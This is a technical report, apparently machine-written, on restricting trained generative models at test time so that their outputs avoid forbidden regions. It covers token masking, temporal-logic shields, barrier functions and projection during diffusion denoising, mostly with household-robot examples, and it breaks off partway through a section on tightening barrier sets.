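# Restricting a trained generative model at test time: keeping its outputs out of forbidden regions without retraining

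## Trained generators, forbidden regions and what it means to restrict them

A generative model learns from many examples and then produces new ones by sampling, which means drawing at random from a learned probability distribution. Language models produce text this way, image models produce pictures, and many robot policies produce movements. This report calls them all *generators*. A generator gives some probability to many outputs that its owner does not want, and a set of such outputs is a forbidden region. Restricting the generator at test time means keeping its outputs out of that region without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Engineers do this by changing how they sample from the model, or by checking and repairing its outputs.

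An owner tells a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen, but the shortest route runs through the bedroom, which is off limits. The robot's makers trained it in other people's flats, so its weights contain no information about this bedroom or the rule. Makers of robot vacuum cleaners already sell a simple form of such a rule. In *The Differences Between Virtual Boundary, No-Go Zone, and No-Mop Zone*, eufy promises owners that the machine will not enter a no-go zone "under any circumstances", and in *How to Set a No-go Zone for Your Jet Bot*, Samsung suggests drawing zones around entire rooms. A machine that plans its route on a map can treat the zone as a wall, but a robot whose movements come from a learned distribution has no such map to edit, so the rule has to be applied in another way.

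### Two kinds of generator

An autoregressive model builds its output one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens: fragments of words in a language model, small coded movements in some robot policies. If $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is a complete output, its probability is a product of next-step probabilities,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler turns these numbers into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and starts again, never revising earlier tokens. The obvious way to enforce a rule is masking, which gives zero probability to the tokens that would break the rule and rescales the others just before the draw. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the resulting guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit and that the model's preferences stay unchanged.

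Diffusion models work on the whole output at once. Training blends a clean example $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$, with more noise and less example as $t$ grows. The network learns the *score* of these noisy samples, $s(x_t, t) \approx \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, which is the direction in which their log-probability rises fastest. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this as learning how a noisy sample should move back towards the clean data. To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise and denoises it by taking many small steps along this direction, usually adding a little fresh noise each time.

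At any point along the way the score also yields a guess at the finished product. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, a method for planning robot movements safely, use the standard expression for it, known as Tweedie's formula:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2 \, s(x_t, t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

The guess approximates the average of all the clean samples that could have produced the current noisy one. Early in the process, that average is vague and can mislead. For example, if half of the plausible paths pass a table on the left and half on the right, their average goes through the table.

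Flow models are closely related to diffusion models. They learn a velocity that turns a noise sample into a finished one, typically without adding noise along the way. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) writes both families as one equation in which the noise term may be zero. It also points out that the early, noisy steps settle a sample's broad layout and the late ones its detail, so a change is less disruptive when it comes early. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, likewise presents the score-based and flow-based accounts as complementary.

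Diffusion models can generate text as well as images, and robotics uses both diffusion and autoregressive models. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, list two language models that work by diffusion, Mercury and LLaDA. In robotics, the kind of diffusion planner that Giaretta and colleagues study turns a random sequence of positions into a path, executes the first part and then plans again. As an autoregressive example, *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) discusses SafeDec, which enforces rules by changing the logits of a robot model's actions, much as one would change the logits of words in a language model.

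### The allowed set and the conditional target

The *forbidden region* is the set of outputs, states or actions that the generator must not produce or enter, and the *allowed set* is everything else. For the cup-fetching robot, an output is a whole route, and a route is allowed if no point on it lies in the bedroom. A grammar often defines the allowed set for text, and for positions in space, a formula can give the distance to the set's boundary. Sometimes there is only a test that returns yes or no for a finished sample. Many correction methods can't work with such a test because they need a measure of how far a bad sample is from the allowed set.

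A *hard constraint* is one that no returned output may break. Guo and colleagues define it as a constraint that a generated sample satisfies with probability one. *HardFlow* (2025), which deals with flow models, describes hard constraints as conditions a sample must meet to be valid. A *soft constraint* makes violations rarer or penalizes them, but does not rule any out. The difference matters most in rare cases. Liang and Yu (2026) observe in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* that a robot planner with good average performance may still occasionally produce a dangerous path.

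What should a restricted generator produce, then? The usual answer is the *conditional target*, the model's own distribution limited to the allowed set and rescaled to sum to one:

$$p(x \mid \text{allowed}) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ allowed}]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p(x')\,\mathbf{1}[x' \text{ allowed}].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. For continuous outputs such as images, an integral replaces the sum. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this target for language models under a grammar, and *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) defines the same target for diffusion models under constraints such as conservation laws.

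Suppose the robot's policy would go through the bedroom with probability 0.6, along the corridor with probability 0.3 and over the balcony with probability 0.1. Then $Z = 0.4$, and the conditional target gives the corridor 0.75 and the balcony 0.25. The corridor was three times as likely as the balcony before the rule and remains so after it. There is a precise sense in which this is the smallest possible change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log (q/p)]$, measures how far a distribution $q$ has moved from $p$. For any $q$ that stays wholly inside the allowed set,

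$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{allowed})\big) + \log\frac{1}{Z}.$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q$ is the conditional target. The second, here $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$, applies to every fully compliant generator and grows as the model's own chance of complying shrinks. If that chance is zero, the target does not exist, so *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), on grammars for language models, assumes a positive $Z$.

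*Rejection sampling* reaches the target exactly by drawing complete samples from the unrestricted model and discarding forbidden ones until it draws an allowed one. Guo and colleagues state that this takes about $1/Z$ draws for each valid sample. The robot would need only 2.5 generated routes on average. At $Z = 0.001$ it would need a thousand, and with a fixed limit on draws it might find no valid route. Rejection sampling also assumes that the robot completes its plan before it moves.

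Sampling from the target without this waste is difficult because, at every step, the sampler needs the probability that the unrestricted model would end in the allowed set if it continued from the current partial sample. This probability cannot be computed exactly for realistic models. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking, because it ignores this probability, generally yields a different distribution from the conditional target.

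The soft version of the target replaces the yes-or-no indicator with a penalty:

$$p_\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(-\lambda \cdot \mathrm{cost}(x))}{Z_\lambda}.$$

The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) organises most of the test-time methods for diffusion models around this formula, with a reward in place of a negative cost. The formula also comes from a minimisation. The distribution $p_\lambda$ is the $q$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}_q[\mathrm{cost}] + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, because this expression equals $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\lambda)$ plus a constant. So $\lambda$ sets how much weight avoiding cost gets relative to staying near the original model. If the bedroom route has a cost of 1 and the other two have a cost of 0, the robot still enters the bedroom about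 7 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 3$ and about 0.4 per cent with $\lambda = 6$. The soft target approaches the conditional one as $\lambda$ grows, but no finite $\lambda$ brings this percentage to zero.

### Barrier functions

Both targets concern finished samples. A robot already on the move needs a rule that it can check at each step, and control engineers have one in the *barrier function*. This is a function $h$ of the current state that is zero or positive exactly on the allowed set. For the robot, $h$ could be the distance in metres from its outer edge to the bedroom doorway, counted as negative once it is inside. The controller may take a step only if

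$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-a)\,h(\text{now}), \qquad 0 < a \le 1.$$

Each step may use up at most a fraction $a$ of the robot's remaining distance to the door. With $a = 0.2$ and one metre to go, at least 0.8 metres must remain after the first step, 0.64 after the second and 0.107 after the tenth. If $h$ is not negative now, then $(1-a)h$ is not negative either, so $h$ cannot be negative at the next step or, by induction, at any later one, and the robot stays out. A smaller $a$ makes the robot slow its approach earlier. At $a = 1$ the condition only requires the next state to be allowed.

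The induction assumes that some available action always meets the condition, and *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition. Plain distance may not meet this requirement. A heavy robot that is ten centimetres from the doorway and needs thirty centimetres to brake is still in the corridor, but no action can keep it there. Such a state is a *dead end*, meaning that it satisfies the constraint but every continuation from it breaks the constraint. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) therefore distinguishes the set of states that satisfy the constraint from a *control-invariant* set, in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. An engineer can often obtain a control-invariant set by shrinking the set of states that satisfy the constraint, for instance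 by subtracting the braking distance from $h$.

Gadginmath and colleagues apply the inequality to the denoising steps of a generator, with the partly denoised sample as the state. They can do this because the inequality does not require a physical machine.

### What to measure

The *compliance rate* is the share of outputs that stay in the allowed set. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) defines it as the probability mass that the generator places on that set, which is $Z$ for the unrestricted model. Experiments can only estimate it. If a robot keeps out of the bedroom in all 100 test runs, its true violation rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so a proof that covers every run is stronger evidence than 100 runs without a violation.

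A robot that never leaves its charger can have a perfect compliance rate, so an evaluation also needs to record *success on the rest of the instruction*, such as whether the cup arrives. Giaretta and colleagues report the two separately for a simulated ball that has to cross a maze with obstacles absent from the planner's training. In their narrow maze, the unrestricted planner averaged about 104 violations and a task score of 1.60. A method that uses projection, moving each noisy intermediate plan to the nearest allowed one, cut the violations to about 37, but the score fell to 0.16.

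The remaining quantity is *closeness to the unrestricted model*. A robot might avoid the bedroom and deliver the cup but move in a way that was unlikely under its training, such as creeping along the balcony rail every time. Outputs far from $p$ tend to lose the competence the generator gained in training. For text, the usual measure is KL divergence, preferably from the conditional target, since compliance alone forces a divergence of at least $\log(1/Z)$ from the original model. For images, researchers often use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a separate network extracts from two sets of pictures.

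### Why restrict at test time

The bedroom rule was set after the robot left the factory, and the neighbours have a different rule. Liang and Yu note that repeated fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) gets expensive as needs change, and may be impossible for a user who has no access to the weights. Rules also change in the middle of a task. eufy's no-mop zones apply only while a mopping pad holder is attached, and *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies language models whose grammar gains new rules partway through an output. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) adds that constraints first stated at deployment typically limit how a robot carries out a behaviour without changing the intended outcome. The bedroom rule is an example, because the robot still has to bring the cup.

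Training a generator only on allowed examples does not remove the need to restrict its outputs. Giaretta and colleagues warn that diffusion planners may generate unsafe plans even when trained only on feasible ones. Huan and colleagues, who favour training-time methods, similarly argue that a network of finite size trained only on allowed samples may still miss the compliance rate its designers wanted.

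Researchers disagree about where the restriction should act. Some would block forbidden steps by removing the offending tokens or actions before the generator draws from them. Others, mostly people who work with diffusion and flow models, prefer to correct the sample as it forms, so that it lies in the allowed set by the end of denoising. Those who care most about preserving the model's own probabilities want to sample from the conditional target itself and accept the extra computation. Advocates of soft guidance push each step away from the forbidden region without excluding anything, and accept some violations in return for flexibility and better samples. Many control engineers would leave the generator unchanged and place a filter between it and the motors that changes each proposed action as little as safety requires. Some would rather state the rule in the prompt or train it into the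 weights. Among them, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) favour fine-tuning in *Integration Matters*, arguing that corrections during sampling shift the distribution and need computationally heavy adjustment.

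## The case for blocking forbidden steps before they are taken

A generator that works step by step computes the probabilities of its next step before taking it, and blocking applies the rule in between. The argument for blocking is an induction, much like the one for barrier functions. A partial output is *completable* if at least one continuation turns it into an allowed whole. The empty output at the start is completable unless the rule forbids everything. If the sampler then takes only steps that leave the partial output completable, every output it finishes is allowed.

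This argument does not depend on the generator, so it holds even if the network is badly trained and has learned nothing about the rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* about agents that are still learning, which can behave safely however slowly their learning converges. Advocates also value a guarantee that covers each output separately. If a policy respects the rule at 99.9 per cent of its steps and its errors are independent, it still breaks the rule in nearly one in five runs of 200 steps.

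### Masking text

*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) describes the loop that most masking software for text follows. A checker, such as a parser for a grammar, reads the text so far and returns a mask with a one for every token that may come next and a zero for every other token. The sampler multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales them before each draw. The loop stops when the sampler draws the end-of-output token, which the checker permits only once the text is complete. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) applies the method to web service calls and refers to the checker as a "completion engine".

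Write $x_{<i}$ for the text so far, and let $m(v)$ be one if adding token $v$ leaves the text completable and zero otherwise. The sampler draws from

$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,m(x_i)}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i})\,m(v)}.$$

For example, a model restricted to a grammar for sums of whole numbers with brackets might have written "(12". It might then assign probability 0.4 to ending the output, 0.2 to a plus sign, 0.2 to a closing bracket, 0.1 to another digit and 0.1 to a second opening bracket. The output cannot end while a bracket is open, and an opening bracket cannot follow a number, so the mask removes both options. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the plus sign and the closing bracket 0.4 each and the digit 0.2. Their proportions stay the same at this step, but the resulting distribution over whole outputs generally differs from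 the conditional target.

The induction covers only outputs that finish. A model can keep adding digits inside the bracket until it reaches a length limit, and the truncated text breaks the grammar even though every step passed the check. A checker that counts the remaining tokens can prevent this by forcing the bracket to close in time.

Language-model tokens also don't match the symbols of a grammar one to one. One token may contain both a space and a quotation mark, which a grammar for JSON (a common data format) treats as separate symbols. A simple mask that compares each token with one symbol at a time will reject this token, and the model has to write the same thing in an unusual way. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer's group measured the effect with the model Mistral 7B on a JSON version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model answered 41.5 per cent correctly without a mask,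 30.8 per cent with the simple mask and 41.8 per cent with one that handles such tokens properly. Mistral 7B is old and small, but the problem is general. A mask that rejects valid steps can make answers worse even though it still guarantees that they follow the grammar.

Types in programming languages are harder to check than brackets. Suppose a program has declared `name` as text, and the model is about to assign a value to a numeric variable. `name` has the wrong type, but `name.length` is a number, so the mask has to leave `name` available. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) handles this with a *prefix automaton*. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them as it reads symbols, and it accepts a sequence that ends in one of its accepting states. In a prefix automaton, every state that a text can reach has a path to an accepting state,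 so any text that reaches a state can be completed. The paper also notes that if the automaton accepts too much, the model can still write every valid program but some of its outputs may be invalid, so the paper's automata accept only well-typed programs.

### From words to actions

Suppose the owner of the household robot adds a rule that it must not enter the kitchen before it has crossed the doormat. The checker then has to track whether the robot has already crossed the doormat. Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses LTLf, a version for finite sequences. Any LTLf formula translates into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences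 satisfying it.

The doormat rule needs an automaton with three states: *waiting*, *free* and *broken*. It starts in *waiting*. From there, crossing the mat moves it to *free* and entering the kitchen moves it to *broken*, and it never leaves either of those states. Before each action, the software predicts where every available action would take the robot and which state the automaton would reach. It masks the actions that would lead to *broken* and samples one of the others. After the robot moves, the software updates the automaton based on what actually happened.

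The same construction works for language models that act by calling software tools, where a typical rule would be to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) translates such rules into logical formulas. At each step, a program called a solver checks whether the formulas can still come out true. If one cannot, the system backtracks and generates something else. With closed models, the system cannot access token probabilities, so it rejects and redraws whole tool calls. Agents built on closed frontier models followed the rules 80.56 per cent of the time on average without any guardrail and 100 per cent with this system.

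*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) uses automata to constrain robot plans written as text. One layer of rules covers how actions are spelled, and another covers which actions may follow which. On the household planning benchmark VirtualHome, Llama 3 8B with these constraints outperformed every model on the leaderboard, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama eight times its size. The models named in that comparison date from 2024, so the result is better evidence that constraints can make up for a model's small size than that they would help a current large model.

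Researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, before they applied it to robot models of this kind. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a *shield* in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They can place it before the agent, to give the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent, to replace an unsafe choice. Only the first arrangement is masking. To build the list, they model a game in which the environment moves and the agent replies. An action counts as safe only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the environment does. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same definition.

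### Dead ends

To stay safe in such a game, the agent has to avoid dead ends, such as the point where the robot can no longer brake before the bedroom doorway. Suppose that on a small map, a robot at A can go to B or C. B is a dead end because it leads only to F, which is forbidden, while C leads to the goal. The policy chooses B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. If the mask removes only F, both moves from A pass the check, and the robot enters B in 70 per cent of runs. At B, the mask removes the only action, so the denominator in the masking formula becomes zero and the sampler has nothing to draw.

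The remedy is to work backwards from F. Start with the set $D_0 = \{F\}$ and repeatedly add every state whose actions all lead into the set:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \text{every action from } s \text{ leads into } D_k\}.$$

B joins in the first round because its only action leads to F. A stays out because it can still go to C, and C stays out because it leads to the goal, where the run ends. Nothing changes in the next round, so the computation stops with $\{F, B\}$. The mask now removes B from the choices at A, and the robot goes to C every time. If the outcomes of actions are uncertain, a state joins the set as soon as each of its actions *might* lead into the set. For rules with memory, the computation runs on pairs of a place and an automaton state.

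Now suppose the robot may also stand still in B. It can wait there forever without entering F, so working backwards from F no longer removes B, and the robot may stay safe without ever reaching the goal. Excluding B requires starting from the goal and repeatedly adding every state with an action that leads into the set, which adds C and then A. The mask then keeps the robot in states from which it can reach the goal. If the map contained a loop, the robot could still circle it forever. A deadline prevents this because the number of steps left becomes part of the state, and the mask forbids any move that would leave too few steps to reach the goal.

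Large maps require more computation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that analysing every combination of state and action in advance takes huge amounts of time and memory. Its shield instead works during the run. For each available action, it computes the highest achievable probability of avoiding a violation over the next $k$ steps and blocks the action if that probability is below a threshold. This saves computation but gives up certainty, since the shield can miss a dead end more than $k$ steps long.

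### Timed rules on frozen robot models

Deadlines and distances are the business of *signal temporal logic* (STL). Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a number, for example "the distance to the charger is below one metre", and its operators carry time limits. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, the study by Yüksel and Aksaray that the discussion of autoregressive robots drew on, uses this rule:

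$$F_{[0,150]}\,G_{[0,10]}(\text{Charger}) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,160]}\,\neg(\text{Bedroom}).$$

$F$ stands for "eventually" and $G$ for "always". The robot has to reach the charger within 150 time steps, stay docked for 10 more and keep out of the bedroom for all 160.

STL also assigns each path a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the path satisfies the rule and grows with the margin. For "always", it is the smallest margin over the period, and for "eventually", it is the largest. If the robot passes 2, 0.5 and 1.2 metres from the bedroom, the path's robustness for staying out is 0.5. If the robot must also come within 1 metre of a charger and its closest approach is 0.4 metres, the robustness for that part is 0.6. The robustness for the whole rule is 0.5, the lower of the two.

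*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies STL rules inside the decoding loop of pretrained navigation policies. It predicts the next state for each candidate action and checks it against the rule. The method has a hard variant and a robust variant, and Kapoor and colleagues test it on three policies, SPOC, PoliFormer and FLaRe. Predicting one step ahead is enough to keep a robot out of a room it can always avoid, but not to ensure that it meets a deadline. For example, suppose a robot has to reach a charger within 60 steps, has used 50 and is 10 steps away. A step in the wrong direction breaks no rule at that moment, but it leaves the robot 9 steps to cover a distance of 11.

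In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested a decoder that checks only the next move. They used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, in simulated homes. The decoder, a comparison method adapted from SafeDec, ranks actions by the policy's preference and the predicted safety margin of the next move. Across six combinations of task and policy, it lowered the average safety cost by 36 to 88 per cent, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Some of this reduction in safety cost came from shorter episodes, which gave the robot less time to do harm.

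Their own method, VICS-G, steps in mainly when the policy is about to repeat an action that has failed or caused a collision. It then ranks the alternatives using an additional score that estimates from recent history how promising each one's future is. Safety cost fell by between 1.9 and 57.5 per cent, and success stayed within 2.5 points of the unrestricted policy. This is good evidence that dead ends matter in practice, but the method does not guarantee that the robot avoids them, because it misses any dead end that does not trigger the check and the score is only a heuristic. The group also tried simulating four possible futures for each of up to three actions, at most once per episode. The share of episodes completed without any safety cost rose from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent, or four more episodes out of 172.

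*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* uses a stricter method, which adds a helper policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. The software simulates each candidate action, then lets the helper control the simulated robot until the deadline. It sets the action's probability to zero unless the whole path satisfies the rule. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions with the masking formula, which the paper derives as the smallest change to the step's distribution, measured by KL divergence, that meets the requirement. Once the robot has satisfied the rule, the original policy runs without restriction again.

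In one experiment, a robot was told to find an alarm clock, and there was one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. The unrestricted FLaRe policy drove straight to the bedroom. Under the charging rule above, the same policy docked first and then found the clock in the bathroom. A different rule closed the bathroom and required the robot to check the stove before docking. The robot checked the stove, docked, and then found the clock in the bedroom.

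In a larger test, three policies were instructed to find a laptop. The rule required them to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, and avoid two others. None of the unmodified policies satisfied the rule in any of 200 runs, as expected, since the instruction did not mention the regions. With the constraint, every run satisfied the rule, for all three policies and both methods of training the helper (funnel-based reward shaping and TGPO). The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot also found the laptop.

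| | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 81.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With funnel-based helper | 71.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| With TGPO helper | 59.0 | 85.0 | 95.5 |

SPOC, which learned by imitating demonstrations, lost the most. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute this to such policies performing poorly in situations outside their demonstrations. They suggest that the TGPO helper lost more than the other because it was more conservative. That explanation fits the test, which rejects an action whenever the helper in use cannot complete the rule, even if a better helper could. With a weak helper, the guarantee therefore still holds, but the test rejects useful actions.

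*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* applies automata to a diffusion policy, which has no short list of actions to mask. At each decision in its navigation experiment, the policy generates 32 short action sequences. A separately trained predictor estimates the result of each, such as an open drawer or a light that is on. The controller then runs the sequence expected to bring the automaton closest to an accepting state. Neither network is trained on the rule. On six compound instructions in CALVIN, a simulated workspace with a drawer, a switch and a sliding door, the controller satisfied the full instruction in 94.3 per cent of runs on average.

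For three extra safety rules, such as keeping the gripper open while closing the drawer, the controller also adjusted the chosen sequence to increase its STL robustness. The share of runs that completed the task and obeyed the rule rose from 14 to 92.7 per cent. This is a strong result for rules the policy was never trained on, but the paper disclaims any guarantee. The automaton can identify dead ends in the rule, but the effect of each movement is still an estimate, and the controller looks only one event ahead.

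An automaton can be used to train a model without blocking any of its steps. Ansarifard and colleagues convert theirs into a penalty during training, which changes the weights, and leave masking at test time to future work. On a small grid with bombs, a Decision Transformer (a sequence model trained to choose actions) went from hitting a bomb in every run to satisfying the rule in every run. At a slightly lower penalty weight, it avoided the bombs but never reached the goal. A related model, the Trajectory Transformer, improved only from 35.3 to 49.9 per cent. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) gave a model the STL formula as an input during training, and the model's paths satisfied three test formulas in 26, 75 and 71 per cent of cases. In both studies the rule influenced the model's tendencies, but nothing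 stopped it from taking a forbidden step.

### What the guarantee needs

Blocking works only if the checker knows where each step leads. For text this is trivial, since adding a token to a string gives a known new string. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* contrasts text with robots, whose rules concern positions while their outputs are actions, so the checker needs a model of how the robot moves. Yüksel and Aksaray prove their guarantee on two assumptions, that the model of motion is exact and that the helper can satisfy the rule from the starting state. In their simulations the robot is a point that moves exactly 0.2 metres at a time, so the perfect scores confirm the proof but don't show whether the guarantee would hold on a real floor. If a wheel slips and no acceptable action remains, the software hands control to the helper and the proof no longer applies. Alshiekh and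 colleagues accept a coarse model of the environment as long as it is conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. This preserves the guarantee but blocks some harmless actions.

The checker also needs an exact test of whether a partial output can still be completed within the rules. Such tests exist for finite automata and for the grammars of data formats. Researchers have to construct one for well-typed code, and no general test can exist for many properties of a program's behaviour when it runs. An approximate test loses the guarantee if it errs towards acceptance, and limits what the generator can produce if it errs towards rejection. Ansarifard and colleagues object that shields handle only rules of the form "something bad never happens". That is fair for rules without a deadline, but the laptop experiment shows that a shield can also enforce a required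 visit with a time limit.

Finally, the steps have to be discrete, so that there is a list of options to mask. They don't have to run from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) enforces automaton rules on models that fill in many tokens at once, by sampling exactly from the allowed combinations at each denoising step. It does not cover context-free grammars, the kind that describe nested brackets. A robot policy that outputs joint speeds as real numbers has no list to mask. Engineers can divide the range into a finite set of commands, which makes the movements coarser, or draw several proposals and reject those that break the rule, though all of them may break it.

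## The case for correcting the sample as it forms

Masking cannot handle a robot policy with continuous outputs, but if the policy is a diffusion or flow model, every part of its output can change until the last denoising step. Software can adjust the unfinished sample between steps, and the network then takes the adjusted sample as input and fits the rest of the sample to the change. Researchers who favour this approach want to use it to enforce a hard constraint.

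A correction made halfway through denoising leaves the network time to reshape the whole sample, though correcting only the finished sample would be simpler. Suppose the household robot must keep off a round rug, and its planner has produced a route with five points on the rug. Moving each of those points to the rug's nearest edge gives an allowed route, but one with sudden kinks that the planner would hardly ever have generated. Giaretta and colleagues warn that repairs after sampling can take a plan far from the learned distribution in this way.

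### Projecting the noisy sample

Projection replaces a point $y$ by the nearest point of the allowed set $S$:

$$\Pi_S(y) = \arg\min_{z \in S} \|z - y\|.$$

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto built a sampler on this operation in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024). It projects the sample onto the allowed set after every denoising step, including the last, so the intermediate samples and the finished sample all lie in that set.

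Suppose the rug is a disc with a radius of 1 metre. A point on the route is now 1.2 metres from the centre, and the next denoising step would put it at 0.9. Projection moves it to 1.0, the edge of the rug. For a disc this takes one division. For a route of several hundred points that must avoid obstacles and also follow a model of the robot's motion, the software has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. Holes in the allowed set make this harder, because a solver can get stuck at a poor solution or find none. In the narrow maze that Giaretta and colleagues used, a general-purpose solver often failed to find allowed plans within its limit of 200 iterations, and only 42 per cent of the projected plans avoided the obstacles even before the ball moved.

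A projected point often lies exactly on the boundary, so even a small error in execution can take the robot across it. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2025) includes a model of the robot's motion in the projection, so that the robot can follow the plan, and tightens the constraint to allow for errors in that model. If the robot can end up 5 centimetres from its predicted position after one step, and such errors add up, the planner would treat the rug as having a radius of 1.05 metres at the first step, 1.10 at the second and so on. Replanning every few steps keeps the margin small. With a large margin, the planner can lose usable routes. It would treat a doorway 40 centimetres wider than the robot as closed once each side had a margin of 20 centimetres.

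Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, rely more on model predictive control, which optimises a short stretch of motion using a model of the robot. Such a controller may fail to converge if it starts from a poor plan at the end of denoising, so they run it at every denoising step. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods on a simulated robot arm, in one scenario with static obstacles and three with moving ones. They also tested the method on a physical arm.

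A penalty on violations can also replace projection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) borrow this idea from constrained optimisation in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*. Each denoising step follows the model and also pushes the sample away from violations, and the push grows stronger while a violation persists. This avoids a full projection at every step, but the penalty may still be too weak when denoising ends.

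### Barrier conditions inside denoising

A barrier condition limits how quickly the sample may approach the boundary, whereas projection acts only after a step has crossed it. For the rug, take $h = |x|^2 - 1$, which is zero on the edge and positive outside. At distance 1.2, $h$ is 0.44, and at the proposed 0.9 it would be $-0.19$. With $a = 0.5$, the condition $h(\text{next}) \ge (1-a)\,h(\text{now})$ requires $h$ to be at least 0.22 after the step. The nearest allowed point is at distance $\sqrt{1.22}$, or about 1.10, instead of the 1.0 that projection returns. The next step may halve $h$ again, so the point can still approach the edge, but over several steps during which the network adjusts its neighbours.

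Unlike the robot in a corridor, a denoised sample starts as random noise, which almost certainly breaks the constraint. Suppose the point starts at distance 0.5, where $h = -0.75$. The same condition requires the violation to halve at each step. After ten steps $h$ may still be $-0.0007$, so the point is still on the rug, and the condition does not guarantee that it will ever leave.

In *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this with a condition that brings the plan into the allowed set within a finite number of denoising steps. An earlier version, *SafeDiffuser* (2023), treats the network's proposed change as a velocity and finds the closest velocity $u$ that satisfies $\nabla h \cdot u + \alpha(h) \ge 0$ at every point of the route, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. This is a quadratic program (QP), a standard problem of minimising a squared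 distance under linear conditions. The paper proves that the resulting plans enter the allowed set and stay there with "almost probability 1".

Forcing a sample into the allowed set by a deadline can require very large corrections. Gadginmath and colleagues object that the functions used to do this grow without limit as the deadline approaches. Enforcing a condition at every step can also leave a point stuck at the edge of an obstacle while neighbouring points keep moving. *SafeDiffuser* therefore adds a relaxed variant and a time-varying one, which tolerate violations early in denoising.

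Mizuta and Leung (2024), in *CoBL-Diffusion*, point out that SafeDiffuser keeps the plan in the allowed set from one denoising step to the next, whereas barrier functions usually keep a moving system in that set over time. A finished route can avoid the rug at every point and still require a heavy robot to turn faster than it can. Many engineers therefore apply the barrier to the executed actions instead.

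### A tube that tightens

Gadginmath and colleagues avoid the deadline by changing the set. They begin with a loose constraint that the noise already satisfies and tighten it during denoising until it equals the real one. Their barrier is

$$\tilde h(x,t) = h(x) + r(t),$$

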